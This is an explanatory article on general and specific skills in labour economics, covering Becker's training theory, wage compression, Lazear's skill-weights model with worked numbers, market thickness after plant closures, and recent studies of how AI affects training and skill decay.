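# Specific and general skills: wage returns, occupational mobility and technological change

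## What general and specific skills are

Human capital is the knowledge and skill that raise what a person can produce and that take time or money to acquire. It is called capital because learning, like buying a machine, means giving up money or output now to get more output later. The American economist Gary Becker turned this comparison into a theory. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) counted medical care, vitamins and information about the economy alongside schooling and training, since all of them raise a person's later income. Research on jobs and wages mostly covers only knowledge and skill.

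Nobody can use a worker's skill without the worker's permission, as Becker pointed out, so workers never have to guard their skills. But they also cannot sell a skill when demand for it falls, the way a firm can sell a machine it no longer needs. They can only use it or leave it idle, so its value depends heavily on where else they could use it.

Economists classify skills by how much of their value survives when a worker changes jobs. A general skill keeps nearly all of its value because it raises productivity by a similar amount in many jobs and firms, while a specific skill loses much or all of it. Suppose a course raises what a worker produces by $100 a week at her present employer. The training is completely general if it would also add $100 at any other firm, and completely specific if it would add nothing elsewhere. Most training falls in between, adding, say, $60 at other firms. In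 *Investment in Human Capital*, the book version of his paper, Becker (1994) counts training as specific if it raises productivity more at the firm providing it than elsewhere. He then treats such training as the sum of a general part and a specific part, which in this example are $60 and $40.

According to an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2005), almost all real training combines general and specific skills. Military flight training is an example. Becker listed fighter pilots among the people whose military training has little civilian use, yet he also reported that well over 90 per cent of US commercial airline pilots of his time had received much of their training in the armed forces. Airlines could use the flying skills that pilots learned there, but not the aerial combat skills.

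### Specific to what?

A skill can be specific to a firm, an industry or an occupation. Firm-specific skill raises productivity only, or mainly, at the current employer. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, lists the examples that teachers of the subject tend to use: knowing where the restrooms are, knowing whom to ask to get something done, and knowing how to work equipment that no other firm has. Many employers value occupation-specific skill, but only within one occupation. Industry-specific skill keeps its value across the firms of one industry. Skills that fall between firm-specific and general are common. *Human Capital Investment and Work Incentives* cites several empirical studies that find human capital that is productive in several firms but not in all.

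How specific a skill is also depends on the market around the worker, so it can change even if the worker's abilities do not. Becker observed that where one firm is almost the only buyer of labour, practically everything its workers learn is specific, because they have almost nowhere else to use it. A welder in a town with one shipyard has a more specific skill than an equally good welder in a port with ten. Lazear made the related point that skill investments that looked firm-specific become more general as markets thicken, meaning that workers can expect more suitable job offers when they look for a new job.

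### Hard cases

Programming computer-controlled machine tools (CNC programming) can count as a general or a specific skill, depending on the comparison. Becker used a similar skill as an example of general training, because steel and aircraft firms value a machinist trained by the army. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner (2022), in *IT skills, occupation specificity and job separations*, treated CNC programming as specific. They reasoned that it would most likely be of limited use to a worker who has to change jobs, since only very particular production processes require it. Becker was comparing one firm with another, while Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner were comparing one occupation with the whole labour market, in which most jobs involve no machine tools. CNC programming is therefore occupation-specific. If the programmer knows only one manufacturer's machine, the skill is narrower still and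 keeps its value only if the programmer moves to a firm that owns that machine.

A common programming language can also count as either general or specific. Lazear treated Java, taken alone, as a general skill because it was in common use throughout Silicon Valley. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner cited Java next to CNC as an "expert" IT skill, which can pay very well in jobs that require it but is of no use in others. They found programming in the training curricula of 27 of the 164 Swiss apprenticeship occupations they analysed. A Java programmer can therefore change employers easily but takes much less of the skill's value into an occupation where nobody writes code.

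How often a skill appears in training curricula is at best a rough guide to how general it is and how well it transfers to a new job. Online research appears in only 11 of the Swiss curricula, and computer-aided design and manufacturing in 46, yet the Zurich economists class online research as "generic" and computer-aided design as expert. They reason that someone who can find information quickly becomes better at whatever else the new job involves, including the parts she has yet to learn. Skill in computer-aided design is useful in itself but doesn't make the worker's other skills more productive.

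A clerk who has spent five years on a booking system that only her employer runs has a firm-specific skill, though some of what she knows, such as how bookings go wrong and what customers ask for, would help her at a competitor. If her employer started selling the system to other firms, the rest of her knowledge would become useful across the industry. By contrast, Lazear remarked that it is unclear why having more firms in a market would make knowing whom to ask inside a company any more general.

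A nurse's training is occupation-specific because it is valuable at every hospital but much less valuable outside nursing. *Labor market returns to college major specificity* reached a similar result using US earnings data. It measures how unevenly the extra pay from a degree is spread across occupations. A degree counts as general if it raises pay about equally in all occupations, and as specific if it raises pay in only a few. By this measure, nursing and education are the most specific degrees, and philosophy and psychology are among the most general.

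Beyond their training, nurses learn things specific to one hospital, and to one unit within it. Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014), in *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, measured the effect of this knowledge with records of about 908,000 patients in 76 hospitals of the Veterans Administration, the US health system for former members of the armed forces. They compared each patient's actual stay with the stay expected for the diagnosis, and followed the same units from month to month as nurses came and went. Patients left sooner when the nurses had more experience on that unit. Experience elsewhere in the same hospital had no significant effect. Extra hours from agency nurses, who hold the same licence but arrive with little or no orientation, did not improve outcomes either.

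The study's month-by-month comparison is a strength because it removes lasting differences between good and bad units, but it measures nurses' productivity, not their pay. These hospitals pay nurses by seniority and credentials and match local wages, so a nurse who changes wards may be less effective for a while without earning less. The hospital and its patients bear some of the harm from the lost specific skill.

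Reading and arithmetic are among the most general skills. Almost any job makes some use of them, and people need them to learn most other things. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (2023) compares occupations by the skills they require and separates "nested" skills, which build on general ones, from skills that do not. Occupations that require more nested skills pay higher wages and require more education, but much of the wage premium disappears after controlling for general skills. Skills that are not nested are associated with lower wages before this adjustment and higher wages after it, because the occupations that use them tend to require few general skills. These are correlations across occupations, so they cannot prove that teaching someone arithmetic would raise the return on a later speciality. They are still evidence against treating general and specific skills as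 competing uses of study time, since much of the return on specialised skills seems to depend on having the general ones first.

### Specialised, scarce and vocational skills

A specialised skill is deep knowledge of one field, but it may still be useful in many jobs. An expert in data management, for example, can work in a hospital, a bank or a warehouse. A worker can also be specific without deep knowledge of any field, because specificity depends on the worker's skill bundle, the combination of skills that a worker holds or a job requires. The less a bundle overlaps with what jobs in the wider labour market require, the more specific it is. *Wie berufsspezifisch sollte die Berufsbildung sein?* (Backes-Gellner and Eggenberger, 2021), an article for SGAB, the Swiss society for applied research on vocational education, compares a worker who combines marketing with customer service and one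 who combines marketing with materials science. It describes materials science as no rarer in the labour market than customer service, but far fewer jobs require it together with marketing, so the second worker has the more specific bundle.

Scarcity differs from specificity because it depends on supply and demand. Few people may understand a system that every firm has scrapped, but no employer needs that skill. General skills can also be scarce, and where few people can read, readers are valuable nearly everywhere. The distinction matters because specific skills are often scarce too. Backes-Gellner and Eggenberger attribute the higher wages in specific occupations to strong employer demand for these skill bundles and a small supply of people who have them. If they are right, part of the extra pay comes from scarcity and could shrink if many more people trained for the same occupation, even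 if the training stayed just as specific.

Swiss evidence indicates that vocational education teaches both general and specific skills, although many writers consider it specific because it prepares people for a particular occupation. Apprentices learn selling techniques at the workplace that are useful in many kinds of jobs, while vocational schools also teach some narrow subjects, such as the law that applies to one trade. Among apprenticeships, SGAB lists pharmacy assistant and hotel specialist as especially general, and dairy technologist and interior decorator as more specific. The number of apprentices in an occupation has only a minor bearing on how specific its skills are. University degrees vary just as much, as the ranking of nursing and philosophy shows.

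### Two claims about pay and leaving

People often describe specific skills as a trade-off between higher pay and freedom to move. *Occupational Specificity* (Eggenberger, Rinawi and Backes-Gellner, 2015) reported clear evidence of this trade-off in Switzerland, where workers with more specific training had higher returns and those with less specific training had higher occupational mobility. Occupational mobility is the movement of workers from one occupation to another, whether chosen or forced. The claims about pay and mobility need separate evidence.

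The pay claim is that workers with specific skills earn more than similar workers with general skills while they work in jobs that use those skills. This extra pay is the specificity premium. Testing this claim requires comparing different people, and those who enter specific training may differ in ability or ambition from those who do not. The exit claim is that workers with specific skills lose more when they leave those jobs. Researchers can test it by comparing the same person's earnings before and after a move, which largely removes the effect of fixed differences in ability. But people mostly move when it suits them, so the cleanest evidence comes from displacement, which is involuntary job loss, for example through a layoff or plant closure.

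Becker's theory of training predicts that firms pay specifically trained workers more than those workers could earn elsewhere. This prediction compares a worker's present wage with the same worker's next-best wage, so it concerns the exit claim. The theory does not predict that these workers earn more than people with general training, and Becker warned that comparing their wages with what they could earn elsewhere gives a misleading impression of how training affects pay.

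Specific skills can make leaving an occupation costly without earning a wage premium, or the reverse. A dairy technologist on average pay may have few similar jobs to go to if the dairy closes, while a nurse during a shortage may earn a premium and find another nursing post within a week. Mobility rates alone do not show whether leaving is costly. Workers may stay because they are stuck or because they are well paid, and high mobility is just as ambiguous. Microeconomic Insights' *When Training and Work Don't Match* summarises a study of German apprenticeships in which, on average, 40 per cent of people work in an occupation other than the one they trained for. Some of them will have moved up and others will have had no choice, but the percentage does not separate the two groups.

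If both claims hold, the better choice depends on how likely a forced move is. As an invented example, suppose a specific bundle pays 110 in its own occupation and 80 after a forced move, while a general bundle pays 100 and then 95. If the probability of a forced move is *q*, expected pay is 110 − 30*q* for the specific bundle and 100 − 5*q* for the general one. The two are equal when *q* is 0.4, and above that the general bundle pays more on average. The calculation leaves out risk aversion and time spent unemployed, which the Swiss research finds to be longer for workers with specific skills. Including either would lower the break-even point.

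New technology can change both *q* and the four wages. To study the effects of artificial intelligence, researchers usually start with AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. This measure is not a forecast of job loss. An occupation with high exposure might lose workers, or it might hire more because their work has become cheaper to buy.

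## Who pays for training and who gains from it

The invented wages of 110 and 100 leave out what each worker's training cost and who paid for it. Becker answered both questions by assuming a competitive labour market, in which firms bid against each other until a worker's wage equals what she could produce at another firm, she can move to that firm at no cost, and firms know how much she can produce.

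Suppose a worker produces 100 a period. Training costs 20, including any output she gives up while learning, and raises her output to 130 in the next period, after which she retires. The example ignores interest.

Suppose training costs 20 and raises a worker's output from 100 to 130. If the skill is general, she would also produce 130 elsewhere, so other firms would offer her up to 130 and her employer would have to match them. The employer would earn nothing from the training and so will not pay for it. The worker will, because her wage rises by 30, which is more than the training costs. She can pay by accepting a wage of 80 instead of 100 while she trains.

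Suppose training costs 20 and raises a worker's output from 100 to 130, but the skill is firm-specific, so other firms would still offer her only 100. If the employer paid the whole 20 and kept her wage at 100, it would collect the whole return of 30. But she would lose nothing by leaving, and if she left for a slightly better offer, the firm would lose its investment. If she paid the 20 and then earned 130, the firm would lose nothing by dismissing her. Becker's solution is for the two sides to share the cost and the return. If each pays 10 and her later wage is 115, each gets back 15.

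| | General skill | Firm-specific skill, shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wage during training | 80 | 90 |
| Outside wage after training | 130 | 100 |
| Actual wage after training | 130 | 115 |
| Worker's net gain | 10 | 5 |
| Firm's net gain | 0 | 5 |

Full competition would eliminate the firm's gain of 5, because rival firms seeking the same gain would bid the training wage up from 90 to 95. The firm would then bear 15 of the training cost, get 15 back later and break even. In Becker's equation, what the trainee could have produced (100) plus the firm's later return (15) equals her training wage (95) plus the cost of training (20).

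The US armed forces of Becker's time did not follow these rules. They paid for much of their recruits' training, then paid skilled personnel less than civilian employers did. They easily filled skilled jobs with first-time recruits, but the more civilian-type skills they taught, the fewer people re-enlisted.

Occupation-specific skill counts as general in this account because many firms value it. Becker's example was carpentry, which mainly raises productivity in construction. No single building firm could easily collect the return on a carpenter's training, so carpenters tend to pay for it themselves. They therefore also bear most of the loss if demand for carpentry falls, whereas a firm that has paid for half of a worker's firm-specific training shares the loss if that training loses its value.

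### Fewer quits and layoffs

When a worker and a firm share the returns to specific training, she is less likely to quit and the firm is less likely to lay her off. Suppose she produces 130 at her firm, is paid 115, and could earn 100 elsewhere. Her wage is 15 above her outside offer, so a slight rise in that offer will not make her quit. The firm earns 15 on her, so a small fall in demand will not make it lay her off. A worker with general training has neither protection, because her output, wage and outside offer are all 130.

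Walter Oi, an American economist, made a similar argument in 1962 by treating labour as partly a fixed cost. *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016), a post on the economist David Glasner's blog Uneasy Money, reproduces the passage in which Oi separated hiring costs from training costs. Hiring costs, such as recruiting and payroll records, do not raise a worker's productivity, but the firm still loses them when she leaves. So even a worker with no specific skill has some protection against layoff if she was expensive to hire.

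In *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, Oi (1983) expressed the theory as an equation in which, at equilibrium, the value of what a worker produces equals her wage, *W*, plus *q*, the cost of hiring and training her spread over the time the firm expects her to stay. In the competitive version of the example, this is 115 + 15 = 130. The firm cannot recover the 15 once it has spent it, so it keeps her as long as her output is worth more than 115. Oi expected occupations with a high *q* relative to total labour cost to have steadier employment and lower turnover, and reported that tests generally confirmed this.

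Oi also argued that firm-specific human capital matters only in large firms, those with a thousand or more employees, because small firms survive by using general-purpose equipment and workers with general skills. If he was right, specific training does little to protect people in small firms from layoffs.

Even in a large firm the protection is limited. If the worker's output falls permanently below 115, she loses the job and goes back to earning 100. If the fall is temporary, the firm may keep her at a loss, because if laid off she might take another job and not come back. Becker noted that a worker who paid for much of her own specific training has good reason to wait for a recall, so the firm can lay her off for a while with less risk of losing her.

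### Why the split matters

Suppose a slump cuts the worker's output to 120. She still produces 20 more than she would elsewhere, so parting would be wasteful. The firm would lay her off if her wage were 130, but would keep her at 115 or 100. Now suppose instead that her output does not fall but another firm offers her 110. Leaving would also be wasteful, but she would quit if her wage were 100. Of the three wages, only 115 prevents both the layoff and the quit. If outside offers vary more than her output does, a somewhat higher wage works better, because quits are then the main risk.

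In principle the two sides could avoid all such losses by renegotiating. If another firm offered her 120, her employer could raise her pay to 125 and still gain 5. The labour economist Hashimoto, who published this account of sharing in 1981 and restated it in 1990, explained why renegotiation often fails. The firm probably knows better what she is worth to it, while she probably knows better what other firms would pay. The firm has reason to understate her value, she has reason to exaggerate her offers, and neither can easily check the other's claim. They may therefore fix the wage in advance and accept that they will sometimes part even when staying together would have been better for both.

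Hashimoto's argument is an important correction to Becker's. Stevens showed in *The Sharing Hypothesis for Specific Human Capital* that the standard model does not by itself predict that wages rise with time in the firm, as sharing was supposed to imply. Sharing does arise in two models she built in which the firm or the worker knows something the other does not.

Where employers and workers can check each other's claims more easily, wages can adjust to changing conditions. Hashimoto used this to explain why Japanese firms rarely laid off their regular workers and paid them partly in bonuses, sometimes about 30 per cent of their total pay. He thought that Japanese firms could build trust more easily than American ones. He saw culture as only part of the explanation, since Japanese turnover had been high until the early 1950s. He argued that rapid growth had later raised the return on both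 skill and trust.

### Why firms pay for general training

Becker's argument implies that competitive firms never pay for general training, but many firms do. In *Beyond Becker*, Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) gathered evidence of this, starting with German apprenticeships. These teach skills that are general in Becker's sense, because firms have to follow a set curriculum and apprentices take an outside exam that other employers can recognise. A trainer at a large bank told Acemoglu and Pischke that apprentices typically had no time to learn about the bank's own products.

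The cost estimates come from a 1991 survey by Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Training. An apprentice cost the average firm DM 29,573 a year and did work worth DM 11,711, which left a net cost of about DM 17,900. This net cost depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to DM 6,340 if part-time trainers count as free because the firm would employ them anyway. If skilled workers also produce twice what they earn, apprentices' work is worth twice as much too, and the average firm makes a profit of DM 5,371. Even then, firms with 500 or more employees lose about DM 7,500 a year per apprentice, so the evidence that large firms bear a net cost looks solid.

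Temporary help agencies in the United States are a clearer example. Many gave free courses in typing and computer skills before placing anyone, and workers owed the agency nothing afterwards. Workers were not paid for their time in training, so they bore part of the cost. Wage studies are less conclusive. Most find that employees in general training do not earn less than others, but firms may pick their better workers for training, who would otherwise have earned more. Becker's account does fit some jobs well. Securities brokers, many of them with business degrees, worked for close to the minimum wage until they qualified.

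Trainees may not pay for training because they cannot afford to. Someone with rent due and no access to a loan may be unable to live on 80. But this does not explain why a firm would pay, since a competitive firm would still have to raise her wage to 130 after training her and would lose its 20. Acemoglu and Pischke concluded that firms must be paying trained workers less than they produce, and that the gap must grow with training.

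They call this a compressed wage structure. Suppose the skill in the example is general, but the worker earns 90 before training and 95 after it. The firm's margin rises from 10 to 35, so it gains 25 for a cost of 20 and will pay for the course. If her wage rose from 90 to 120 instead, the firm would still underpay her by 10, but its margin would not grow and it would have no reason to train her. The firm adds training until the cost of a little more equals the extra output minus the extra wage, or *c*′ = *f*′ − *w*′.

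Several things can compress wages in this way. Changing jobs is hard, so firm and worker bargain over what she produces, and the firm keeps part of any increase. Unions and minimum wages raise the pay of the least skilled most. If a worker produces less than the minimum wage, training can raise her output without raising her pay, though the firm must have some other market power over her to employ her at all. General skills may also be worth more in combination with specific ones. For example, knowing a software package is more useful to someone who also knows her division's goals.

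*Why Do Firms Train?* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1998) models a labour market in which an employer learns over time which of its young workers are able, but other firms do not. Laid-off workers are less able on average, so other firms offer job-seekers low wages, and an able worker who quits cannot prove her ability. Her employer can therefore keep her while paying her less than she produces, and profit from training her. The model has one equilibrium in which many workers quit, so employers have little hold over them and train little, and another in which few quit and firms train a lot. The paper found "some support" for the model in data on German apprentices.

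A worker who takes a free course from her employer pays for it later by earning less than she produces. Acemoglu and Pischke note that imperfect labour markets make general skills specific in practice, because the worker cannot get their full value elsewhere. Lazear argues instead that firms pay for training because they use the same general skills in different proportions.

### Training workers whom AI outperforms

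With AI, a firm may have to train people for work that a machine already does better. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, modelled a firm whose AI system is more productive than the worker but sometimes fails, leaving her to do the task alone. The firm decides how much of the work to route through her. Involving her lowers output now but keeps up her skill for later, so the lost output is the cost of training. As evidence that skill fades without use, they cite a study of experienced endoscopists, whose rate of finding adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI became routine in their work.

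If there is only one firm and workers cannot leave, the firm trains them only as a fallback for when the AI fails. It involves the least skilled workers most in the work, because they have the most to learn and because wages rise faster with skill at the top of the range, so raising skill costs the firm less at the bottom. The firm trains less if the AI will become more reliable, since it will need the fallback less often. Future improvements in the AI's output when it works do not affect how much the firm trains.

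A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain, because workers get less practice. In the model, a worker keeps her skill only if the share of work routed through her is at least γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the probability that the AI fails, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. With Singh and colleagues' illustrative values of φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, she must be involved in about 57 per cent of the work if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, and about 92 per cent if it fails 5 per cent of the time.

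In the version of the model with two firms, workers choose between employers that pay the same wage for the same skill. Becker's worry applies again, because a worker can take her skill to the other firm. When workers care little about learning, firms invest less in training than the single firm did. When workers care a lot, firms can recruit them by offering jobs that build skill. Such jobs attract higher-skilled workers most, because extra skill raises their future pay most, so firms may shift training from the least skilled to the most skilled of the workers whom the AI outperforms.

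This theoretical result rests on strong assumptions. Pay depends only on the skill a worker already has, so she cannot get more training by accepting a lower wage, as trainees do in Becker's model. Singh and colleagues report that their main results held in a numerical exercise where firms could also offer bonuses. They also assume that employing the worker is always profitable, so the firm never stops hiring beginners.

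Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, studied that possibility in Switzerland. They presented hypothetical automation scenarios to recruiters at more than 2,800 firms, covering over 100 occupations. The recruiters planned to cut entry-level training places, with larger cuts when they expected automation to take over more tasks or arrive sooner. The effect was markedly stronger in large firms and in occupations that were routine-intensive or highly exposed to AI.

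Most of the planned cuts reflect lower expected demand for the occupation itself. Less than a third of the average cut comes from what Gschwendt and Schilter call erosion of the training pipeline, in which firms train fewer people although they still need trained specialists. That share is substantially higher when automation covers a large part of the tasks. One possible reason is that apprentices in Germany recovered about 40 per cent of their gross cost by doing useful work. If AI takes over that work, training costs the firm more even if it needs as many specialists. The experiment measures what recruiters plan to do in imagined situations, so actual cuts could be smaller or larger.

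### When the seller of a technology pays

A technology's supplier may pay for training, as well as the worker or her employer. General Motors works with dozens of US community colleges to train technicians on its own diagnostic and repair tools, and Amazon and Microsoft certify people who can design systems on their cloud platforms. Many employers value these skills, so by Becker's reasoning the trainees should bear the cost. Menaguale (2025) explains in *Stellar Skills* why a supplier might pay part of it. If more people learn to use its system, wages for that skill fall, the system becomes cheaper for firms to adopt, and the supplier sells more of it.

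Menaguale tested the idea on Google's release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning program, as open-source software in November 2015. Developers could then study and adapt the code for free, which made it cheaper to learn skills that complemented Google's cloud service. Developers who knew TensorFlow were more than twice as likely as others to use that service at work. Judging by US job advertisements, employers' use of Google's cloud rose substantially after the release, with no comparable change for Amazon's or Microsoft's. Among advertisements that gave a salary, the extra pay for jobs requiring Google cloud skills fell sharply.

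The results fit the theory but don't isolate the training effect. TensorFlow may have drawn firms to Google's cloud because it was useful in itself, and firms that adopted the service later may have paid lower wages anyway. If the theory is right, people who had already learned the skill at their own expense lost part of their wage premium, while newcomers could enter the speciality more cheaply but earned less in it than they would have before.

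Menaguale's model also complicates the case for competition policy. A dominant supplier does harm by charging more for its system, but its profits give it a reason to pay for training, a reason that grows with the productivity of its technology. In her simulations, stronger competition among suppliers does not always make people better off, particularly where workers are reluctant to switch from one system's skills to another's.

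## Skills as bundles used in different proportions

Lazear argued that firms pay for general training because they use the same skills in different proportions. This idea began as an answer to a puzzle about pay. Many wage studies find that a year with the same employer raises pay by nearly as much as a year of general work experience. If firm-specific skill is the reason, workers must learn almost as much that is useful only at their own firm as they learn that is useful everywhere. Lazear thought this implausible. He pointed out that an academic economist gains something from knowing how his university works, but far more from the economics he picks up in seminars and from colleagues.

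Some of the pay gain may not come from skill. Lazear acknowledged that Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko had judged many of the estimates too high, because people who stay in a job differ from those who leave. Firms may also pay senior workers more than they produce, either as an incentive to junior staff or because long-serving workers are better at extracting money. Lazear suggested distinguishing firm-specific skill from overpayment by whether the firm gains or loses when a worker dies. The firm loses if she had firm-specific skill, because she produced more than it paid her, and gains if it was overpaying her for her seniority.

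Lazear's own explanation does not require any skill to be valuable to only one firm. He described a small Silicon Valley start-up he knew that made tax software for businesses. Its managers had to know some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many employers use each skill, but few if any use all three in the same quantities. A manager who left might find a job that used his tax and economics but little of his Java, or his tax and Java but little of his economics. In the 2009 article version, Lazear replaced tax with accounting and suggested that only one firm might want people trained in all three subjects.

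### The model

Suppose there are two skills, A and B, and every firm uses both. A worker's pay at a given firm is

*y* = λA + (1 − λ)B

where λ is the firm's skill weight on A, a number between 0 and 1. A firm with λ = 0.8 cares mostly about A, and one with λ = 0.5 cares about both equally.

The worker trains in one period and earns in the next. Training costs her C(A, B). With probability *p* she then stays at her first firm, whose weight is λ₁. With probability 1 − *p* she has to leave and lands by chance at another firm. Because pay rises in a straight line with the weight, only the average outside weight, λ̄, affects her expected pay there. She chooses A and B to make this as large as possible:

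*p*[λ₁A + (1 − λ₁)B] + (1 − *p*)[λ̄A + (1 − λ̄)B] − C(A, B)

The solution has two conditions, where C_A and C_B are the costs of learning a little more of each skill:

C_A = *p*λ₁ + (1 − *p*)λ̄

C_B = *p*(1 − λ₁) + (1 − *p*)(1 − λ̄)

A worker keeps learning a skill until the cost of a little more equals the weight she expects her employer to put on it. Only her own firm's weights matter if she is certain to stay, and only the market's average weights matter if she is certain to leave.

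Suppose the cost is (A² + B²)/2, so each extra unit of a skill costs more than the last. Her first firm weights A at 0.8, and other firms weight it at 0.5 on average. The conditions give A = 0.5 + 0.3*p* and B = 0.5 − 0.3*p*. The table compares three possible bundles.

| Bundle (A, B) | Training cost | Pay at first firm | Average pay elsewhere | Net gain if she stays | Average net gain if she leaves |
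|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (0.8, 0.2) | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Balanced (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| In between (0.65, 0.35) | 0.2725 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.3175 | 0.2275 |

The specialist's expected net gain is 0.16 + 0.18*p*, which equals the balanced worker's 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. The best bundle at that point is (0.65, 0.35), with an expected net gain of 0.2725.

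Both the pay claim and the exit claim hold in this example. The specialist earns 0.18 more than the balanced worker while she stays, and loses 0.18 on average when she leaves. Her average pay then equals the balanced worker's, but she has spent 0.09 more on training. Her new pay is also less certain. It could be anything from 0.20, at a firm that uses only B, to 0.80, at a firm that uses only A, while the balanced worker earns 0.50 at any firm. Lazear's model ignores this risk because it assumes that workers care only about average pay.

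### Who loses most by leaving

A worker who moves to a firm with weight λ₂ loses (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B). The loss is large when the new firm weights skills very differently from the old one and the worker has much more of one skill than the other. In the worked example, a worker who chooses the best bundle for her circumstances loses 2*p*(λ₁ − 0.5)² on average.

The loss when a job ends therefore grows with *p*, the chance of staying, because someone who expects to stay learns more of what her firm wants. The loss is 0.09 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.162 when *p* is 0.9.

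The loss also grows with how unusual the job is. With *p* at 0.5, raising the first firm's weight on A from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the average loss from 0.09 to 0.16. Lazear expected large losses in new industries, which tend to combine skills in unfamiliar ways, and among people leaving large firms, where turnover is low and workers have less reason to diversify. Evidence on firm size cannot easily distinguish his theory from the theory of firm-specific skill. Lazear thought the latter did not predict larger losses for people leaving large firms, but Oi's argument that firm-specific skill matters only in large firms leads to the same prediction.

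Workers' skill bundles become more specific to their firm the longer they stay. A newcomer has to survive two rounds of possible layoffs to reach the third period, while someone already in the second period has to survive only one. The longer-serving worker is therefore more likely to still be there in the third period, so she puts more of her further learning into the mix of skills the firm uses.

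A worker can also earn more by leaving. Suppose her first job weights skill A at 0.5, other firms weight it at 0.7 on average, and she knows she will move. She learns 0.7 of A and 0.3 of B, and earns 0.50 at the first firm and then 0.58 on average elsewhere.

Lazear simulated the model to see whether it could produce the large pay gains that had puzzled him. When he spread firms' weights evenly between 0 and 1 and set *p* at 0.9, the gain from tenure was 0.15, about 30 per cent of the gain from experience. The ratio reached about 90 per cent only when he assumed that every firm used one of the two skills and not the other. The tax start-up, by contrast, needed several skills at once. The model can explain a sizeable gain from tenure, but in this two-skill form it matches the highest estimates only when firms differ extremely in the skills they use.

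### Why firms help to pay

A worker who may have to leave does not want to pay the whole cost of a lopsided bundle. At *p* = 0.5 she would choose (0.65, 0.35), and a firm that wanted her to learn (0.8, 0.2) instead would have to compensate her by at least 0.0225. So firms share the cost of skills that look general, and Lazear expected them to pay a larger share when their mix is more unusual. Geel, Mure and Backes-Gellner (2011), in *Specificity of occupational training and occupational mobility*, found this pattern in apprenticeships, where firms bore higher net costs in occupations with more specific skill mixes.

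Cavounidis and Lang (2019), in *Ben-Porath meets Lazear*, gave a different reason for firms to pay for training. In their model, workers choose their jobs, but changing jobs is costly. A worker who intends to stay still has a reason to learn skills that other firms want, because a better outside offer raises her pay at her current firm. Her employer responds by paying for extra training in the skills it uses, which weakens her incentive to train for other firms. Cavounidis and Lang proposed testing this idea by offering free general training to people already in a job. More workers should leave if they choose the subject, and more should stay if the firm chooses it.

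### Becker's firm-specific skill as a special case

Becker's two kinds of training both fit into Lazear's framework. A skill is completely general if every firm gives it the same weight, and completely firm-specific if only one firm gives it a positive weight. The worker who produced 130 at her own firm and 100 elsewhere had learned a firm-specific skill worth 30 to that firm. Lazear accepted that such skills exist but doubted that they could explain much of pay.

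The two theories differ most clearly in what they predict when a worker has more employers nearby. If no other firm values one of her skills, additional job offers don't help her find another job that rewards it, but if other firms merely weight it differently, each additional offer improves her chance of finding a similar job.

### Market thickness

Lazear modelled a thicker market by letting a worker who loses her job choose between two offers. Suppose half of the other firms weight A at 0.8 and half at 0.2, so the average is still 0.5. The specialist (0.8, 0.2) earns 0.68 at a firm that favours A and 0.32 at one that favours B. With one offer, she expects 0.50. With two, she has a three-in-four chance that at least one comes from a firm favouring A, and she expects 0.59. Her average loss falls from 0.18 to 0.09, and a third offer would halve it again.

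Thicker markets also encourage people to specialise. With two offers, her expected outside weight rises from 0.5 to 0.65. If *p* is 0.5, her best bundle becomes more lopsided, moving from (0.65, 0.35) to (0.725, 0.275), yet her average loss on leaving falls from 0.09 to 0.0675.

Lazear assumed that a worker with two offers takes the one from the firm whose weight is closest to her old firm's. This understates the benefit of a second offer. The specialist's pay keeps rising with the weight on A, so she should take the offer with the highest weight, even if it is higher than at her old firm. The balanced worker gains nothing from extra offers, since she earns 0.50 everywhere. Similarly, in the model in *Jacks of All Trades and Masters of One* (Martellini and Menzio, 2021), easier job search brings fast economic growth for workers whose productivity varies a great deal between jobs and minimal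 growth for workers who are about equally productive in all of them.

Firm closures provide the best evidence that thick markets reduce losses. Moretti and Yi (2024), in *Size Matters*, followed 423,000 American workers who lost their jobs in 120,000 closures between 2011 and 2017. They defined a market as one industry in one commuting zone, and compared workers from large and small markets within the same zone to keep differences between cities from distorting the results. Before the closures, the two groups had similar earnings and employment. Afterwards, college graduates from a market at the 90th percentile of size were about 11 percentage points more likely to find work within a year than those from a market at the 10th percentile, and high school graduates were about 7 points more likely. The change in earnings was also more favourable in the large markets, by about 19 per cent for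 college graduates and 7 per cent for high school graduates.

For most outcomes, Moretti and Yi found that large markets brought larger benefits in industries whose workers seldom move to another industry after a closure, such as hospitals and airlines. Lazear's model predicts this difference, unlike a theory of purely firm-specific skill. More vacancies alone could help any job-seeker, whatever her skills, so they would not obviously produce it.

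The mix of jobs in a city matters to laid-off workers, as well as the number. *Skill Remoteness and Post-Layoff Labor Market Outcomes* (Macaluso 2023) measured how much an occupation's skill requirements differ, on average, from those of all the jobs in a city. Production work is closer in skills to other local jobs in Charlotte, a centre of transport and manufacturing, than in San Diego, where the largest employers are in health care, higher education and wireless technology. Workers laid off from jobs unlike most others in their city earned over $10,000 less in the next four years than workers laid off from more typical jobs. Most of the difference came from lower wages in the new job, and little from shorter hours, as the model would predict if these workers had to accept work that made less use of their skills.

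Neffke, Otto and Hidalgo (2017) studied German workers who lost their jobs when establishments closed, and one of their findings conflicts with Lazear's model. As expected, workers found jobs faster and had smaller losses in regions where their old industry was large. But they had larger losses and searched longer where other industries that used related skills had a strong presence. Lazear's model predicts the opposite, since related industries should put similar weights on the same skills. However, the model leaves out competition for jobs, and a region with many related industries may also have many people with similar skills applying for the same vacancies.

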